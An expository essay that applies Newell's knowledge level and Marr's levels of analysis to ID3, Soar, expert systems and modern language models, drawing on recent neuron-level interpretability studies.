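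Prolog is a programming language that stores facts and rules and answers questions about them. If someone enters that all men are mortal and that Socrates is a man, Prolog will answer that Socrates is mortal. It can't determine whether Homer is mortal, however long it runs, until someone adds that Homer is a man. That addition changes its knowledge, and an observer who knows what people have typed in can predict every answer.

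### Why generalising resists prediction

Ross Quinlan's program ID3 learns to classify objects from examples. In Dietterich's illustration, every object is red or black, small or large, and square or circular, and ID3 has to learn which are pretty and which are ugly. After one example, a small red square that is pretty, it classifies everything as pretty. After a second, a large black square that is ugly, it switches to the rule that red objects are pretty and black objects are ugly.

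The examples don't logically imply ID3's rule about colour. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object, and the examples cover only two. Each of the other six could be pretty or ugly, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible classifications, all consistent with the examples. The rule that small things are pretty fits the examples just as well as the rule about colour, but the two rules give different classifications for a small black circle.

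The principle of rationality doesn't help an observer predict what ID3 will do after the second example. After the first, ID3 behaves as if it knew that everything is pretty, and the second example contradicts this. The observer has to look at the symbol level, where ID3 stores its rule as a tree of questions and prefers the smallest tree that fits the examples. Even then, the observer can't predict whether the tree will use colour or size, because that choice is arbitrary.

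The class also depends on where the observer draws the system's boundary. LEX, a program for solving calculus problems, generalised from examples to learn which step to try first. It could already solve every solvable problem by searching long enough, so the whole program learned only at the symbol level. The part of LEX that recommended steps, considered on its own, learned at the knowledge level because at first it could not recommend any.

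Dietterich suggested two ways to deal with programs like ID3. One was to extend the principle of rationality with a general theory of how to revise beliefs, most likely based on probability. The other was to ask in which environments a particular learning method works well. Leslie Valiant's theory of "probably approximately correct" learning, published in 1984, takes the second approach. Suppose a program has 1,000 candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that fits 200 randomly chosen examples. A rule that is wrong more than 5 per cent of the time has a chance below 0.95²⁰⁰, or about 0.000035, of fitting all 200. Even if the other 999 rules are all this inaccurate, the chance that any of them fits all 200 examples is below 4 per cent.

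The guarantee depends on the correct rule being among the 1,000, just as Marr's theory of stereo vision depends on surfaces being mostly smooth. Marr's scheme therefore suits ID3 better than Newell's does. A researcher giving a computational theory of ID3 can say that its preference for small trees is a good one wherever simple rules tend to be true, without claiming that ID3 deduces its rules from what it knows.

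### Expert systems and the level that Steels added

Builders of expert systems used the knowledge level mainly as a design tool, to describe what a program needed to know before they chose a programming language or a format for its rules. In 1985 William Clancey pointed out that MYCIN and several programs on unrelated subjects followed the same pattern, which he called heuristic classification. MYCIN, for example, could go from a low white blood cell count to the more general finding that the patient's defences were weak. A rule of thumb linked weak defences to a class of infections, and further evidence narrowed the class to a particular bacterium. KADS, a European method for building such systems, similarly described an expert's facts, inferences and tasks separately from the program.

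These models contain more structure than Newell's knowledge level, which has no place for a sequence of steps. In *Components of Expertise* (1990), the Belgian computer scientist Luc Steels proposed a "knowledge-use level" between the knowledge level and the program. He argued that a list of what an expert knows leaves out how the expert copes with practical limits, such as too little time or data that are hard to get. The new level covers how to divide a task, what order to do the parts in, and what access to knowledge each part needs.

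Suppose a van won't start, and a mechanic knows the cause is the battery in 60 per cent of such cases and the fuel pump in the other 40 per cent. Testing the battery takes 2 minutes and testing the pump takes 30. If she tests until she has confirmed the fault, starting with the battery takes 2 + 0.4 × 30 = 14 minutes on average, and starting with the pump takes 30 + 0.6 × 2 = 31.2 minutes. Both plans find the fault, so if that is her only goal, the principle of rationality allows either one. At Steels's level, a designer would choose to test the battery first.

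Newell would probably have assigned such choices to the symbol level, as he did with his own problem-space model. Steels's level has no separate medium or law of behaviour, so it is not a systems level in Newell's sense. It is better understood as a stage of design, which is useful because a programmer who has only a list of an expert's knowledge still has most of the work to do.

### How close Soar came

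The Soar architecture was Newell's own attempt to build a system of general intelligence. In 1989 Rosenbloom and colleagues assessed its intelligence, which they defined as how close a system comes to the knowledge level. They distinguished intelligence from generality, the range of goals and knowledge a system can handle. By their standard, a perfect noughts-and-crosses program would be very intelligent but hardly general.

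Soar keeps its long-term knowledge in if-then rules. A single rule may supply what it needs, or several may do so together, each triggering others. If the rules don't settle a choice, Soar searches in a subgoal. This search is slow, but with enough resources it can reach anything Soar knows in Newell's sense.

Soar's only way of learning is chunking. When a subgoal produces a result, Soar creates a rule whose conditions are the facts the result depended on and whose action is the result. If a delivery program written in Soar searches for a while and finds that the ring road is quicker in heavy rain, it can choose the ring road immediately the next time it rains heavily. Chunking therefore brings Soar's behaviour closer to that of an ideal agent without changing what Soar knows, and Dietterich classed chunking by itself as symbol-level learning. Combined with information from outside, chunking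 can also store new facts, as Prolog does. Dietterich thought Soar would need another mechanism to generalise as ID3 does.

Rosenbloom and colleagues found that Soar handled knowledge of how to act adequately, which didn't surprise them, because they had designed it to solve problems. Memory for facts and past events was more difficult. Suppose Soar sees the nonsense syllable "gaf" in a list and copies it in a subgoal to remember it. The copy depends on the syllable it saw, so the rule Soar learns retrieves "gaf" only if "gaf" is already present. Rosenbloom and colleagues called this the data chunking problem. They solved it by having Soar construct the syllable from elements it already knew, such as letters, and use the syllable it had seen only to guide the construction.

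The same difficulty arose again when Soar had to learn pairs, such as answering "bej" to "gaf". The rule it learned required the letter "b", which is part of the answer. Soar had to store a partial description of the answer and use that to look up the rest. Soar could also mistake the source of a memory, because it couldn't inspect the conditions of its own rules. After seeing a large ball and a green ball in similar situations, it might wrongly conclude that it had seen a large green ball.

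A Soar program may recognise "gaf" from a list it has learned but be unable to recall it. This seems to violate the knowledge level, where anything an agent has learned is available for every later goal. But there are only 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings, so a program that could generate them all and check whether each was familiar would eventually find "gaf". By Dietterich's definition, such a program knows what was on the list, and its failure to recall "gaf" belongs to the symbol level. The knowledge-level description therefore still holds, but it can't be used to predict whether the program will answer within a minute.

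Rosenbloom and colleagues chose not to add separate learning mechanisms right away, because new mechanisms can interfere with existing ones and adding them early would have kept the researchers from discovering what chunking could do. Later versions of Soar added separate memories for facts and events. Rosenbloom and colleagues thought the most important gap was the relation between Soar's mechanisms and the principle of rationality. For example, Soar can detect that its preferences are missing or inconsistent, but not that they are wrong. If its preferences clearly favor the slower road, it takes that road without searching.

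### Marr's levels in a language model

A language model is a neural network that engineers train on enormous amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Ku and colleagues apply Marr's levels to such models as follows:

| Level | Question about the model | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Computational | What problem did training set, and what would an ideal solution be? | The training objective, and departures from the rules of probability |
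| Algorithmic | What representations and processes does the model use? | Patterns of error, judgments of similarity, word associations |
| Implementational | How do its units and connections carry these out? | Measuring activity inside the network and changing it |

One example at the computational level is a test of GPT-4 by Thomas McCoy and others. If a model's basic problem is to predict text, it should do better when the right answer is a common piece of text, even in tasks where this ought not to matter. GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97 per cent of the time when there were 30 but only 17 per cent when there were 29. It decoded messages in a simple cipher with 51 per cent accuracy when the answer was a likely sentence and 13 per cent when it was an unlikely string of words.

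Probability theory explains why a good predictor might behave like this. Suppose a model's rough count of the letters favours 29 over 30 by two to one, but 30 appears ten times as often in text. The odds are then five to one in favour of 30, so a system that predicts text should answer 30. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and much stronger models have replaced it, so current models may show gaps of very different sizes. The reasoning still applies to a newer model to the extent that text prediction shapes its answers.

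The example also shows that a language model has more than one computational theory. A user who asks for a count poses a different problem from the one the model was trained to solve, so GPT-4's answer of 30 can be a wrong count but still a good guess for the training problem. Engineers also train models on people's preferences, which adds another objective. Marr's cash register is a simpler case because its designers and users wanted the same thing.

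For the algorithmic level, Ku and colleagues use experiments on models that process images as well as text. These models accurately find an object with a distinctive feature, such as one red shape among blue ones. When only a combination of features identifies the target, such as a red circle among red squares and blue circles, the models do worse as the number of other objects grows. The models also report combinations that aren't there, such as a red circle in a picture of a red square and a blue circle, and do so more often when objects share features. People make similar mistakes when they have to take in many objects at once. Ku and colleagues conclude that the models probably process the objects in parallel and represent colours and shapes as separate, reusable features. This inference from behaviour is reasonable, although different mechanisms can produce the same errors.

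At the implementational level, researchers intervene in the network itself. In activation patching, they run a model on two texts, copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and see whether the output changes. This method has helped identify "induction heads", components that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that came after it.

But Marr's implementational level concerned physical parts, and an artificial neuron is a number in a program that can run on many kinds of chip. In his terms, then, much of this research is about the algorithm. Ku and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks make the algorithmic and implementational levels harder to distinguish. Placing the research at the implementational level makes sense if, as McClamrock suggested, "implementation" means whatever carries out the steps of the layer above.

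### What the knowledge level predicts about a language model

A language model can use a new fact in many ways. If someone tells it that a bridge is closed, it can suggest another route, draft an apology for a late parcel or work out which other deliveries are affected. An observer can predict these answers without knowing anything about its neural network, so the knowledge level fits a language model much better than it fits an engine computer.

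An observer who ascribed to GPT-4 the ability to count would not have expected it to succeed with 30 letters and fail with 29. It can also be hard to decide which beliefs to ascribe to the model. When researchers asked GPT-4 directly whether women are poor managers, it advised against stereotypes. When they asked it to match words with names, it often linked "Julia" with home and wedding, and "Ben" with management and salary. Observers who see only one of these answers will ascribe different beliefs to the model depending on which one they see.

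Dietterich's classes also separate the things people call learning in a language model. Training on text resembles ID3, because the text doesn't logically determine how the model will respond to a sentence it has never seen. Telling a model about the bridge is more like adding a fact to Prolog, although the model is less reliable and may lose the fact when the conversation ends. Engineers do something close to chunking when they train a model to immediately give answers it could already reach by writing out its reasoning.

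### Looking for symbols among the neurons

A computer running a language model has a symbol level because it runs a program, but the program's symbols stand for the network's numbers and the operations on them, not for bridges or people. In Newell's scheme, something must connect the model's knowledge of bridges to the machinery, so it matters whether the network itself contains symbols.

Hugging Face's *J-Space* describes a language model's main store as a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text. Attention blocks move information between positions, while MLP blocks, which contain the neurons, work on each position separately. Both kinds of block add their results to the vectors. In Newell's terms, the vectors are the medium and the blocks are the components. This resembles the register-transfer level, where fixed units combine groups of bits and pass them on. It isn't yet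 a symbol level, because the description doesn't specify what any of the numbers stand for.

Each neuron calculates one number from the vector it receives, multiplies its own fixed vector by that number and adds the result to the store. In 2023 Anthropic reported that the neuron "turns out not to be a natural unit for human understanding". Many neurons responded to unrelated things, and the leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs several unrelated concepts into each one. Researchers therefore trained other networks to separate the concepts.

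Nick Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this explanation in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He treats a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90 per cent of these halves have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related ones, and 2 to 4 per cent remain unexplained. In an earlier project that he started at OpenAI, only about 1.7 per cent of neurons were found to be interpretable, even by the most generous measure used. He thinks much of the apparent confusion comes from neurons whose jobs have grown in stages. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" grew to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

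Goodfire's more technical companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this account. The researchers studied a model that sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the activity in these groups raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons. Another model used these descriptions to distinguish text that makes a neuron fire from random text, with 95 per cent accuracy. Some neurons, however, had several unrelated jobs.

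Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, studied both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the store in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. It adds "John" in both cases, for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning in most layers they moved it to.

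Symbols need stable meanings, so these findings make networks look more like symbol systems than they did in 2023. But an explanation in terms of neurons can still be very long. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous group inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 models needs per token to keep the rise in error at 2.9 per cent. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. When Newell explained an action by what a theorem prover knew, he had in mind a structure that a programmer could find. A word choice that depends on 286,000 small contributions has no such simple explanation, even if each contribution is easy to describe.

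Researchers can also find meanings that aren't there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) recall a study in which standard brain-scan analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. They point out that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random connections, which have learned nothing. Descriptions of neurons are therefore more convincing if they predict what happens when someone changes the neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that adding neurons' outputs steers a model's behaviour about as well as methods that need special training.

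The second study also bears on when to ascribe knowledge. Developers sometimes train a model to "unlearn" dangerous facts, so that it no longer gives the right answers. Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An observer who judges the model only by its answers would say that it doesn't know the facts, but someone who can look inside it has reason to disagree.

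### From single meanings to structured expressions

A neuron that means "John" is not by itself a symbol in Newell and Simon's sense, because symbols must combine into expressions that a system can build and take apart. Fodor and Pylyshyn raised this objection to the neural networks of the 1980s. Unlike the simplest of those networks, a language model keeps a separate vector for each position in the text, so in "the van is following the tram" it can keep the van and the tram distinct and use attention to relate them.

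There is some evidence that networks also work through intermediate results. To name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, a model can first identify Texas and then Austin. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of neurons that encode steps such as going from a city to its state, and they could change the model's answer by changing these neurons. They also found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

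The image models' errors are evidence against an exact symbol level. A symbolic program that stores "red square" and "blue circle" as two records doesn't report a red circle just because the picture contains many objects with shared features. A network that makes this error has something like expressions, but they follow laws only approximately, as Smolensky expected of the symbol level.

### Does this count against Newell?

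Newell's claim that no single item in a system is the knowledge still holds. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. This fits Newell's account at least as well as expert systems do, where people are tempted to call a single rule the knowledge.

Newell's claim that symbols carry the knowledge fits language models less well. Most of a language model's knowledge is in the weights of its connections. While the model is answering a question, it doesn't create, copy or modify its weights, and none of its expressions gives it access to a particular weight, so the weights aren't expressions by Newell and Simon's definition. A defender could widen the definition to include any structure that carries information, but then Marr and Poggio's stereo network would qualify too, even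 if it were built as a chip, and the physical symbol system hypothesis would no longer rule out much. The success of language models is therefore evidence against the view that a system has to store its knowledge as symbols, and not only against the idea that symbols look like Lisp expressions.

It doesn't refute the physical symbol system hypothesis, though, because that hypothesis concerns whole systems, and a language model's system includes the text it reads and writes. The model can write an expression, read it later, write a revised version and carry out an instruction the expression contains. Apart from limits on length and reliability, this comes close to what Newell and Simon required.

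The written symbols also affect how well a model performs. Ku and colleagues report that language models chose between gambles almost rationally when they wrote out their reasoning first. Without it, their choices were noisy and sometimes ignored the probabilities. But writing out reasoning made models worse at recognising faces, learning artificial grammars and learning categories with exceptions, all tasks where putting thoughts into words also hinders people. Symbols seem to help some kinds of intelligent action and hinder others. A counterexample to Newell and Simon would have to match the full range of human action without writing anything down, and researchers would have to find no structured expressions inside it.
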